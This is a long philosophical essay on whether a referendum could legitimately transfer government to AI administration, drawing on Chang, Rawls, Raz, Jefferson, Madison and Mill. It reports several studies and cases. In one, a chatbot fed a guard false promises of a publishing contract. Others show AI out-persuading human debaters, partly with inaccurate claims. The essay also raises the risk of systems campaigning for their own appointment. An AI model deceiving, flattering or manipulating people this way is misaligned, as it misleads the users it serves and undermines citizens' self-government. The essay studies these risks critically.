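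This is worse than an ordinary defeat, after which the losers can try again. The encyclopedia discusses persistent minorities, such as some indigenous peoples, who lose every vote because the rest of the country never shares their outlook. They can suffer even under a well-meaning majority, because they never get to correct its biases or shape a society that makes sense to them. According to Christiano, this undermines the majority's authority over them. A single loss would put the forty in the same position.

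People often defend simple majorities on the ground that they favour neither option, whereas a two-thirds rule favours whatever already exists. That is true when voters can reverse either result. In this case supporters who lose can ask for another referendum, but opponents who lose cannot once the veto has lapsed. Suppose that the country votes every five years and that each vote has a 20% chance of ending in a yes, whatever happened before:

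chance of at least one yes in five votes = 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Self-government would probably disappear within about twenty years, although it was the clear favourite every time. Requiring more than 51 votes for an irreversible change would partly correct this.

### Do the dissenters' claims come first?

Chang's theory seems to offer the minority stronger protection. A woman among the forty who has spent her life arguing planning cases, for example, has a claim not to be placed permanently under systems that she can't question or remove. Her claim is a given reason, so under Chang's priority rule the country's commitment cannot outweigh it.

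The best reply is that the commitment doesn't have to outweigh anything. What the country owes to people who vote no is already one of the things voters should weigh when they compare the options. If they gave those claims their proper weight and still found the options on a par, raising the claims again would count them twice, which is the mistake Chang finds in using people's wants to break a tie.

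This reply is logically sound, since a reason can be real without being decisive. But the voters may not have been able to weigh the claims properly, because nobody knows how many dissenters there are until the votes are counted. In the worked example, AI administration does best when self-direction has a weight of 0.4, where it leads by 0.4 points. Suppose that its total falls by 0.02 points, at every weight, for each person permanently placed under it against her will. That figure already allows for the milder complaint of yes voters who would have to wait for another referendum if they lost.

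| People who vote no | Lead of AI administration at a weight of 0.4 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 | The options can still be on a par |
| 20 | 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 | Self-government is at least level at every reasonable weight |
| 40 | 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 | Self-government is better at every reasonable weight |

Voters who expected ten dissenters could sincerely judge the options to be on a par and commit to AI administration. The count would then show that they had been wrong about a given reason and that their commitment could not decide the matter. A preliminary vote would help by showing people, before they commit, how many of their fellow citizens object.

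The reply also doesn't answer claims about who has the right to decide. If a woman has two job offers that are on a par, her brother may agree that they are, but this doesn't entitle him to accept one for her. Her right to decide isn't an advantage of either job, so it doesn't belong in the comparison. If the forty object that they will lose their jobs or their influence, voters can weigh those losses against shorter hospital queues. But parity doesn't answer the objection that the sixty have no right to settle the question for them permanently.

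So the supporters still need an argument, such as Christiano's, that the majority was entitled to decide. If that argument succeeds, the forty have a given reason to comply, whether or not any of the sixty committed to anything.

### May a government teach people to value the result?

The supporters promised that people would come to value life under AI administration, and after a yes vote the government might try to make this happen. Philosophers disagree about whether a state may encourage one way of life over another.

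The American political philosopher John Rawls thought that free people will always have reasonable disagreements about how to live. In *Political Liberalism* he argued that a state may therefore use its power only within basic principles that all reasonable citizens could be expected to accept. People with different religions and philosophies can support these principles for their own reasons, forming what he called an overlapping consensus. The state may not enforce one view of the good life, but it may encourage the virtues that fair cooperation needs, such as tolerance and a willingness to compromise.

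Rawls could allow a ministry to publish the systems' error rates and to teach schoolchildren how to challenge a benefits ruling, but not to teach them that life is better without politics. For the same reason, he rejected the idea that the state should treat taking part in politics as the highest human good. But he counted equal political rights among the basic liberties, so he would object to letting the veto lapse even if the government promoted no view of the good life.

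According to the encyclopedia, Christiano doubts that this sort of restraint is fair to everyone. Suppose a citizen believes a life without politics is better. Rawls asks her to leave her most important reason out of the public argument, and she must then live in a society that falls short of her standards. It isn't obvious that she has lost less control over her society than people who live under laws based on a philosophy they reject.

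Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that governments may promote good ways of living. He held that people need autonomy, which means being the author of one's own life to a significant extent. Autonomy requires a range of worthwhile options as well as freedom from coercion and manipulation. Raz thought autonomy was valuable only when people use it to pursue something good, so a state may support worthwhile pursuits and discourage empty ones, for instance by subsidising the arts. But it normally may not force people into a good life, because coercion damages their autonomy.

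Raz would therefore first ask whether life under AI administration is worth living, because voting for it can't make it so. If people used the time they saved to raise children, play music and look after their neighbours, the government could praise that life in schools and pay for concert halls. It would also have to leave people enough worthwhile alternatives. Raz didn't think autonomy requires every option to stay open. A country that closes its last coal mine ends mining as a career without taking away its citizens' autonomy. But the proposal would close off more than a career, because standing for office, campaigning for a new law and serving on a planning committee would all become pointless. A government could reply that unions, clubs and charities offer similar satisfactions, but many people who care about politics want to decide what their country does.

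Rawls and Raz would disagree about a lesson that presents a life without politics as admirable. Rawls would reject it as official support for one view of the good life, while Raz could accept it if the view was true and the teacher explained the alternatives honestly. Both would condemn a system that paid benefits late to people who criticised it. Raz would also reject a public chatbot that quietly steered people away from bad news about the systems, because he would consider it manipulative.

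### People who come of age later

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (6 September 1789), Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind another. He wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, who may use it and enjoy what it produces but don't own it outright. A man's rights over his land end when he dies, so he can't burden it with debts that his successors must pay. A society has only the combined rights of its members, so it can't do this either.

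Jefferson estimated how long a decision could last by starting with a simplified generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and die together 34 years later. At 21 they can bind themselves for 34 years, at 22 for 33, and at 54 for one. Real generations overlap, so he turned to the mortality tables of the French naturalist Buffon. For a society with 23,994 births a year, the tables implied 348,417 people over 21. Half of them would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounded to 19 years. After that, most of the adults who made a decision would be dead. He concluded that every law and constitution naturally expires after 19 years, and that anyone who enforces it for longer does so by force and not by right.

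People now live longer, so his method would give a longer term. Suppose that everyone in the referendum country lives to 82, that its 100 adults are spread evenly between 18 and 82, and that each one who dies is replaced by someone turning 18. After *t* years, the number of adults who took part in the vote is:

100 × (1 − *t*/64)

When the veto lapses after ten years, about 16 of every 100 adults will never have voted on the proposal, and after 32 years that will be true of 50. If support was the same at every age, only about 51 of every 100 adults will have voted yes when the veto lapses, and a year later yes voters will no longer be a majority. The stakes also vary with age. Anyone over 72 on polling day will die before the veto lapses, while an 18-year-old will live without it for 54 years. That weakens the case for giving everyone an equal vote, because Christiano thinks the justice of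 an equal say is clearest when people have roughly equal stakes.

In his February 1790 reply, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison doubted that politics could work on Jefferson's terms. If all laws expired together, property rights would lapse too, and people would fight over how to replace them. A constitution that needed constant renewal would lose the respect that comes with age, and the country might be left without a government between constitutions. Madison also thought that people who benefit from improvements left by the dead can owe something in return. For example, a debt incurred to repel an invader may be fair to later generations, who would otherwise live under the conqueror. He asked only that the burdens they inherit not exceed the benefits.

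Madison's broader answer, which defenders of constitutions still give, is that every constitution binds people who had no part in making it. They assent tacitly by living under it without objecting. If tacit assent didn't count, even majority rule wouldn't bind a newcomer, since she never agreed to that either. Supporters of AI administration can use the same argument. A no vote would also leave future citizens under a constitution they didn't choose.

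But Madison infers assent only "where no positive dissent appears", and silence is evidence of assent only if objecting could change something. People born under an ordinary constitution can campaign to amend it, so their not doing so is at least weak evidence of what they accept. People born after the veto has lapsed might keep quiet because they approve or because objecting would make no difference.

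Jefferson thought that even the power to repeal laws was not enough. He pointed out that the people can't easily assemble, that their representatives may not represent them fairly, and that factions and bribery obstruct repeal. A bad law can therefore survive long after most people have turned against it. He wanted laws to expire unless the living renewed them.

When one of Jefferson's laws expires, control returns to the living. The veto in the referendum proposal also expires, but the law then stays in force and the living lose control over it, just as the people who voted for it begin to die out. For the first ten years, young adults can block what they object to, so they are in much the same position as people who inherit any constitution. After that, they have less power over their own government than the voters had on polling day.

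Jefferson's letter contains a similar bargain. He imagines Louis XV and his contemporaries borrowing money from Genoa to "eat, drink, and be merry", on condition that the lenders charge no interest for 19 years and then collect it for ever. Jefferson thought the next generation would owe the Genoese nothing. The comparison isn't exact, since AI administration might leave behind better hospitals and not just an empty treasury. But the hospitals could at most oblige later generations to pay for them and maintain them. It is hard to see how accepting such a benefit could deprive people of any say in how their country is run.

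A country could deal with Madison's practical worry by letting AI administration expire after about 30 years unless voters renewed it, and by holding the renewal vote several years before the expiry date. It would also need to keep enough trained officials to take over, or voters would be renewing AI administration only because they had no alternative.

### When the systems influence the vote

By polling day, many voters will have asked an AI system what to think about the proposal. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) warns that AI can give people the appearance of a momentous choice while weakening the abilities they need to make one, including the ability to form an aim, test it, argue about it and revise it. Ji gives the example of a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time. A chatbot praised the poems, promised him a publishing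 contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and sent him to meet an agent who didn't exist. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversations and took them by train to the company's office.

The guard was told plain falsehoods, but Ji argues that the illusion doesn't require any. A system can make an open question look settled by ranking the options or attaching a probability of success to each. Suppose an AI assistant shows a voter a forecast that AI administration has a 90% chance of improving her life. The forecast may be well calibrated, but it depends on a standard of improvement that the vote could change. Ji wants systems to disclose such limits, to suit the circumstances of people least able to bear a mistake, and to help them return to the alternatives they gave up if the advice turns out badly. The paper is a philosophical argument and doesn't try to measure how common the illusion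 is.

Ji takes the terms opting, converting and drifting from Ullmann-Margalit but changes the meaning of converting. Ji's convert is "coercively moved" into a new outlook, while the convert in Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting* only feels compelled, as Tolstoy may have when he went to live among the peasants. Ji cites her later paper, *Big Decisions*, but the difference from the earlier essay matters when judging a vote. A vote cast under threat is not free, but if a voter says yes because her conscience seems to leave her no alternative, nobody has interfered with her and there is no reason to discount her vote.

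The voter who worries Ji most may not be converting in either sense. She believes she has a real choice and knows it is momentous, but a system has shaped how she sees the alternatives. She could still be opting under Ullmann-Margalit's definition, which depends on what she believes about her situation and not on how she came to believe it. To say what has gone wrong, we need a further standard, such as whether she heard an accurate case for each side and had a chance to question it.

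Experiments can test how far AI can move people's opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June 2026 and since revised, reports four preregistered studies with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the studies of opinion, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how much more each kind of human persuader moved people than the control conversation did, and how much more AI moved them than each kind of human persuader did.

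| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans, in points | Additional effect of AI, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers gave the humans considerable help. The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, averaged eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before the second study, 43 of them spent eight more hours practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their place. None of the human persuaders in these two studies reliably did better than AI. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

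AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the AI had to write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about equally, and participants mostly could not tell when a partner was making things up.

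In a separate study, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control conversation, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of this wore off. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants from the first three studies again, typically ten months after they took part. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating about four and a half months later.

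A temporary change of mind can still settle a question permanently. Suppose that 45 of the 100 voters favour AI administration on the eve of the referendum, and that 20 of the 55 opponents discuss it with an AI system. At the rate found in the experiments, about ten of them would switch sides and the proposal would win by 55 to 45. With human persuaders instead, it would get 50 to 52 votes and might fail. Ten months later most of the effect would have faded, but the result would stand.

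This calculation probably overstates the danger. The participants were paid to spend a median of 14 minutes in conversation, and the debaters had picked issues they expected to be persuasive on. People are likely to hold firmer views about how their country should be governed, and they would hear from both sides. The experiments also tested systems that researchers had told to persuade, not systems arguing for their own appointment.

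Persuasion alone doesn't make a vote illegitimate. Human campaigners persuade people too, and someone who changes her mind because she has learned something true has voted well. The objection is stronger when the information is false, or when the company that would supply the AI administration also decides what its chatbots say about the referendum. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies could tilt a contest by choosing which positions their models argue for, even if both sides have equal access to the models. Labelling AI-written messages would probably not be enough, since in earlier work they cite, telling people that AI had written a message didn't make it less persuasive.

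A second vote ten months later would be a better safeguard, because much of the first campaign's influence would have faded. It would work only if the systems stopped campaigning in the meantime.

### What would make the vote legitimate

These views set different conditions for a vote that binds people, and a vote could meet some while failing others.

| View | The vote is legitimate if |
|---|---|
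| Christiano | everyone has an equal say and keeps the core democratic and liberal rights, including the chance to reopen the question |
| Waldron | people can speak and organise freely beforehand, every vote counts equally, and citizens still settle later disputes about their rights |
| Chang's ordering of reasons | the voters have counted the dissenters' claims in full and the options are still on a par |
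| Rawls | supporters can justify the arrangement without relying on one view of the good life, and equal political liberties survive |
| Raz | the new life is worth living, worthwhile alternatives remain, and nobody coerces or manipulates people into it |
| Jefferson | the arrangement expires within a generation unless the living renew it |
| Madison | later citizens can make their dissent count and inherit no more burdens than benefits |
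| Ji | people have the time and support to question what AI tells them, and can return to the alternative if it fails |

The lapse of the veto breaks most of these conditions, because people could no longer reopen the question, make dissent count or return to self-government. A revised proposal could meet more of them. It would keep the veto and let people end AI administration altogether. The arrangement would expire after 30 years unless voters renewed it, and it would require two votes ten months apart, with no campaigning by the systems involved. This would be AI administration at the second degree. If the proposal passed fairly, the forty would have good reason to accept the administration's rulings while they campaigned to end it. They would have no duty to value it, and Rawls would still forbid the government to teach their children that they should.

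## Ask whether the power to decide can be given up

Suppose that all 100 voters in the referendum case favour AI administration and that nobody will be born after the vote, so the decision binds no one against her will. It would still differ from most political decisions, because the voters would be voting away their power to decide. Once the veto lapsed, they would never settle another public question.

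### The self-defeat objection

The supporters need Chang's theory to explain how a vote could create a new reason, but critics can turn the same theory against them:

1. Rational agents do more than recognise reasons and respond to them. When their given reasons run out, they can commit, and so help to determine what they have most reason to do. Chang thinks this ability is central to rational agency.
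2. The ability also explains why committing is better than tossing a coin. Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, suggests that it is good for people to exert their agency, and that by committing they control what they have most reason to do instead of leaving it to chance.
3. Under the third degree of AI administration, AI systems settle every later public question, including those on which the given reasons have run out. People have no further occasion to commit to anything as a public.
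4. So by committing to AI administration, people give up what made it worth committing in the first place.

The supporters may still be consistent. A shopkeeper who sells her shop makes one last decision about it, and she may be right to sell. But if the supporters praise the vote as an act of self-determination, they must also count the later acts it rules out. A country that holds an election every five years would give up ten of them over the next fifty years in exchange for one referendum. That loss is a given reason against the proposal. In the worked example, it belongs in AI administration's low score for self-direction.

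Supporters might reply that most citizens never commit to anything in public life, because officials and judges settle the hard cases. Chang would agree that officials do this. In her interview with Yeoh, *Ruth Chang* (2024), she describes how a judge can shape the character of her court by committing to some values over others. One court may give more weight to a defendant's poverty, and another to the economic cost of the crime. Citizens have some influence over such commitments as long as they can replace the officials or change the law, but the third degree removes both the officials and that influence.

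The objection fails at the first degree, since people still make the decisions. At the second degree, an AI system might settle some hard choices, such as whether to spend a fixed budget on large families or on disabled children, but next year's parliament could take those choices back.

### When people can't withdraw

Chang distinguishes an internal commitment from a promise. A promise needs someone to receive it, whereas a person can commit internally without anyone noticing. In her summary of the standard Hollywood romance, Jill won't settle for a promise from the carefree Jack. She wants him to resolve, by himself, that she is the one. Without that, his wedding vow would seem insincere.

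An internal commitment lasts only while the person's will stays behind it, and Chang tests for this by asking how things strike that person. Suppose a woman has committed to giving Harry a kidney if he needs one. If his need no longer strikes her as a special reason to give him one of her kidneys, she has lost that commitment.

Withdrawing may still have serious consequences for her. Harry has probably come to rely on her, which gives her a reason to make amends or even to meet some of his expectations. Chang notes that lawyers call this alimony. The consequences are minor only when the other party can't rely on the commitment, as when a teenager commits to a distant celebrity.

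During the ten years of the veto, a voter's commitment to AI administration is a little like a commitment to a marriage, because the arrangement depends partly on people like her not vetoing rulings they dislike. After the veto ends, her commitment is more like the teenager's, because the systems will govern her the same way whether or not she stays committed.

This makes it hard to see what the lapse is for. People who stay committed will keep the arrangement without the lapse, and so will people who no longer care about the arrangement but find that the hospitals now depend on it. The lapse makes a difference only if people would otherwise decide to leave. Its best defence is that they might decide badly, for example if one scandal frightened a majority into scrapping systems that had saved thousands of lives. But a country could guard against panic without giving up the power of recall,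 by requiring two recall votes held a year apart.

Supporters might also argue that people can have a commitment they didn't make themselves. In a dissertation on constitutional precommitment, Rothwell (2025) argues that real commitments need not be self-imposed. If Rothwell is right, a constitution might commit citizens who never voted for it. Supporters would still need a separate argument to show that those citizens may never undo the commitment.

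### Mill on selling oneself into slavery

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considered the similar case of a man who sells himself into slavery. Mill thought that society should generally let adults do as they like in matters that concern only themselves, partly because a person's voluntary choice is evidence that he finds what he chooses desirable, or at least bearable. But a man who sells himself gives up all later use of his freedom in a single act, which defeats the purpose of leaving him free to choose. Mill concluded that freedom can't require that a person be "free not to be free", so the law should not enforce the contract.

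Mill adds that once the man is a slave, his staying no longer shows that he accepts the life, because he can't leave. Madison's argument from tacit assent fails for the same reason once the veto has lapsed.

The comparison has limits, because an owner controls where a slave lives and whether he sees his children, while citizens under AI administration might keep all their private freedoms. Mill also recognised that ordinary life constantly requires people to accept some limit on their freedom, and the voters would give up only one part of theirs. But that part protects the rest, because if the systems that draft the law later restricted where people could live, nobody would have the power to stop them.

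Mill's argument also holds when the owner is kind, because the man who sells himself has still used his freedom once in order to end it. The argument depends on whether he can get that freedom back, so it applies only to the third degree. If followed strictly, it would give a court a reason to strike out the clause that ends the veto and enforce the rest of the referendum result.

### Vows and marriage

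Opponents of the proposal have to explain why people often admire commitments that rule out later ones. Few people would say that a monk's vow is self-defeating, even though he promises lifelong obedience and gives up the chance to marry, own property or choose where to live.

Before a Catholic monk can take perpetual vows, he must spend at least a year as a novice and at least three years under temporary vows, and he has to decide again at each stage. Even after taking perpetual vows, he can ask the Church to release him, and no modern state would force him back to the monastery.

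Married people can usually leave too. Wilhelm von Humboldt held that either spouse should be able to end a marriage just by declaring the wish to. Mill thought this too simple, because someone who has encouraged another person to build a life around the marriage, or has had children in it, has acquired obligations that a declaration can't cancel. Chang makes much the same point about withdrawing a commitment. Neither Mill nor Chang concludes that people should be unable to leave.

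If the voters had promised one another to live under AI administration, they could also agree to release one another from that promise, as the parties to Gilbert's joint commitments can. But if they did so after the veto had lapsed, they would still be under AI administration.

Marriage also differs from the third degree in that it rules out some choices but gives the couple new ones to make together, such as where to live and how to raise their children. The comparison with vows therefore supports trying AI administration for a long time, taking it seriously and accepting that leaving will be difficult, all of which a country could do at the second degree.

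### What Chang says about AI

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang welcomes AI's help with government decisions about taxes, regulation, healthcare and even war. She also rejects the proposal that machines should only advise people and never decide for them. She argues that no government could enforce such a ban worldwide, and that algorithms already decide which news people see and who qualifies for a mortgage.

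Her condition is that the machines must recognise hard choices. She says today's systems don't allow for options on a par, so they can rank one option above another when neither is better. Choosing at random wouldn't solve the problem. She thinks a coin toss may be acceptable when people are uncertain which option is better, but never just because the options are on a par.

She explained her solution to Yeoh with the example of a hospital that can spend money on premature babies or on patients with diabetes. When the system reaches a hard choice, it alerts a committee. If the committee commits to the babies, the system changes its algorithm just enough to rank treating them first, and the hard case becomes an easy one. She says these machines can never be fully autonomous because people have to step in at such points. Church Times (2024) reports the same conclusion from her published chapter,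 that it isn't good enough to delegate final decisions to machines.

According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang argues that even if a system learned to predict correctly what the committee would commit to, the prediction would not replace the commitment. What people do in a hard choice helps determine what they value afterwards, so if they never commit, their values and the machine's will diverge. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she compares this to letting well-meaning parents choose your career and your spouse. Their choices may not be bad, but you become the version of yourself that they want.

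Chang's 2013 chapter explains why a commitment creates a reason only for the person who makes it. If you could will that Harry's need is not a reason for me to help him, while I willed that it is, I would have contradictory reasons, which Chang thinks is impossible. The argument rules out an AI system committing on the public's behalf, but it leaves unclear how a committee's commitment could give a reason to the rest of the hospital.

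Chang's proposal may be difficult to build. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that AI agents designed to optimise several objectives are structurally unable to identify incommensurable options, and that keeping a human in the loop isn't enough in many settings. Chang's team is working on the problem. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project that uses simplified "toy" models, and names politics and governance among the areas where the approach could help.

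The number of cases referred to people also matters. Suppose a system handles 10,000 planning applications a year. If it refers 3% of them, a committee that meets weekly gets about six cases each time and can discuss them properly. If it refers 30%, the committee gets about 58 and will probably approve whatever is in front of it. Storing the committee's commitments would reduce the load by turning hard cases into easy ones, but in 2045 the system might still be applying a commitment that the committee made in 2030 and has since abandoned. Stored commitments should therefore expire after a few years unless people renew them.

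With those precautions, Chang's proposal would fit the second degree. It is incompatible with the third, because the systems would then have nobody to hand a hard choice back to.

### Delegation as a reasonable strategy

People often have good reasons not to decide things themselves. *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 1998) examines the strategies people adopt in advance to avoid or simplify later decisions. Someone might follow a rule, take one small step at a time, or delegate to a friend who knows more. Legislatures also delegate when they leave pollution limits to an environmental agency.

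Delegating usually moves the work to someone else, who may already have too much to do. AI systems could reduce this drawback, which makes them attractive delegates. According to a later chapter with the same title, *Second-Order Decisions*, delegating makes sense when a person has a particular difficulty in taking responsibility, such as a lack of information or a moral problem, and a suitable delegate with enough time and expertise is available. Both conditions could hold at the second degree. For example, a minister whose family owns building land has a moral reason to let someone else decide planning cases, and an AI system that had performed well in trials could read every file.

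When people lack reliable information and have reason to fear unexpected harm, as in the referendum, the chapter instead recommends the small, reversible steps that Ullmann-Margalit suggests to opters.

A strategy should keep down the sum of two costs:

total cost = cost of making decisions + cost of mistakes

Suppose that self-government costs a country 10 billion a year in time and effort and 20 billion in mistakes, a total of 30 billion. AI administration costs 1 billion in time and effort and 14 billion in mistakes, a total of 15 billion. But each year there is a 2% chance that the AI systems start to go badly wrong, after which their mistakes cost 100 billion a year instead of 14 billion.

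If people can correct the systems within a year, the risk adds 0.02 × 86, or about 1.7 billion, to the average annual cost, and delegating is still much cheaper. If nobody can correct them, the risk builds up, and after *n* years without a veto the chance that the systems have gone wrong is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. By the tenth year it is about 18%, which adds 15.7 billion and brings the expected cost of AI administration to 30.7 billion, slightly more than self-government. By the thirtieth year the expected cost is about 54 billion. The systems are equally good in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from whether people can correct them.

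The chapter warns that no single scale can measure all these costs, which include guilt and regret as well as money. People also sometimes want to take responsibility for a decision even when someone else would decide better. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit give the example of elected officials, who may refuse to hand a decision to experts because voters elected them to make it.

### Do people already hand value judgements to AI?

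Supporters can say that people would still have plenty of hard choices in private life, about careers, partners and children. This is a good reply to the claim that AI administration would destroy rational agency altogether, since most of Chang's own examples are private. But the reply doesn't show that people may give up the public choices. Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices* argues that whether to delegate a decision to AI depends on the structure of the choice and the values at stake, not on whether the decision is personal.

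The reply also assumes that people will keep making their own private choices. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs that some have stopped. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Among other things, they measured whether users handed moral judgements to Claude. They rated a case as mild if the user occasionally asked for Claude's opinion, moderate if the user regularly relied on it to say what was right, and severe if the user systematically left moral judgement to it.

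One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations and a more capable one rated the rest, so that no researcher had to read private messages. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases of users handing over value judgements. If an assistant had 100 million conversations a day, that would be 10,000 to 100,000 cases.

The researchers also measured whether Claude might distort users' beliefs about reality and whether users left value-laden actions to it, for instance by sending a partner messages that Claude had written. Moderate or severe cases of at least one of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about society and culture, and fewer than 1% of those about software. This should trouble supporters, who expect people to keep making their own decisions about relationships.

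In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, though the kind of people who send feedback may have changed. Users also gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average. That could mean people enjoy flattery, or that many of them really want to defer to someone.

These figures measure the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues distinguish deference from disempowerment, which they say requires that people end up with false beliefs, value judgements that aren't authentically theirs, or actions that conflict with their values. For example, someone may defer to Claude on whether to forgive her brother and get an answer that expresses what she already cared about. The researchers found no conversation in which a user had clearly adopted a value judgement that wasn't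 her own. But they saw only single conversations, not the users' lives, and someone who has adopted a machine's values may never notice or come back to complain.

The ratings are approximate too. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and a severe case rated as moderate counts as a success. The screening step missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Two of the four authors worked for Anthropic when they wrote the paper, so they were studying their own company's product.

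The study shows that in a small share of conversations, users already hand over their moral judgement, without any vote or official decision to allow it. It counts conversations rather than people, so it can't show how many users do this. It also doesn't show how citizens would behave if AI systems ran their government.

### When delegation has become drift

Chang allows some drifting. She told Yeoh that people who can't yet commit may try one option to see whether they can stand behind it. She did this herself when she tried law, found she couldn't commit to it, and left for philosophy. A country could try AI administration in the same way, but only if it knew what it was trying to find out and was able to leave.

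Delegation can turn into drift even at the first degree, where people formally make every decision. One sign is that nobody can say who decided to delegate a task, why, or when they will review the decision. If a housing ministry began using a system's rankings during a staff shortage and still uses them six years after the shortage ended, it has probably drifted.

If the number of hard cases that a system refers to people falls from 300 a year to 40, the committee's earlier commitments may have settled the rest, or the system may be ranking options that are really on a par. Auditors could take 100 cases that the system decided alone and ask people to judge them afresh. If the people find neither option better in 30 of those cases, the system has been making hard choices without flagging them.

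An experiment could show whether a committee still decides the cases that reach it. Suppose the system suggests an answer in 200 hard cases, and officials show the suggestion to the committee in a random half of them. The committee picks the suggested option in 52 of the 100 cases where it can't see the suggestion, and in 93 of the 100 where it can. If the options are on a par, the suggestion can't be the better answer, so the committee is mostly deferring to the system, and the government could stop showing it the suggestions. In easy cases, the same difference might mean only that the system had noticed something the committee had missed.
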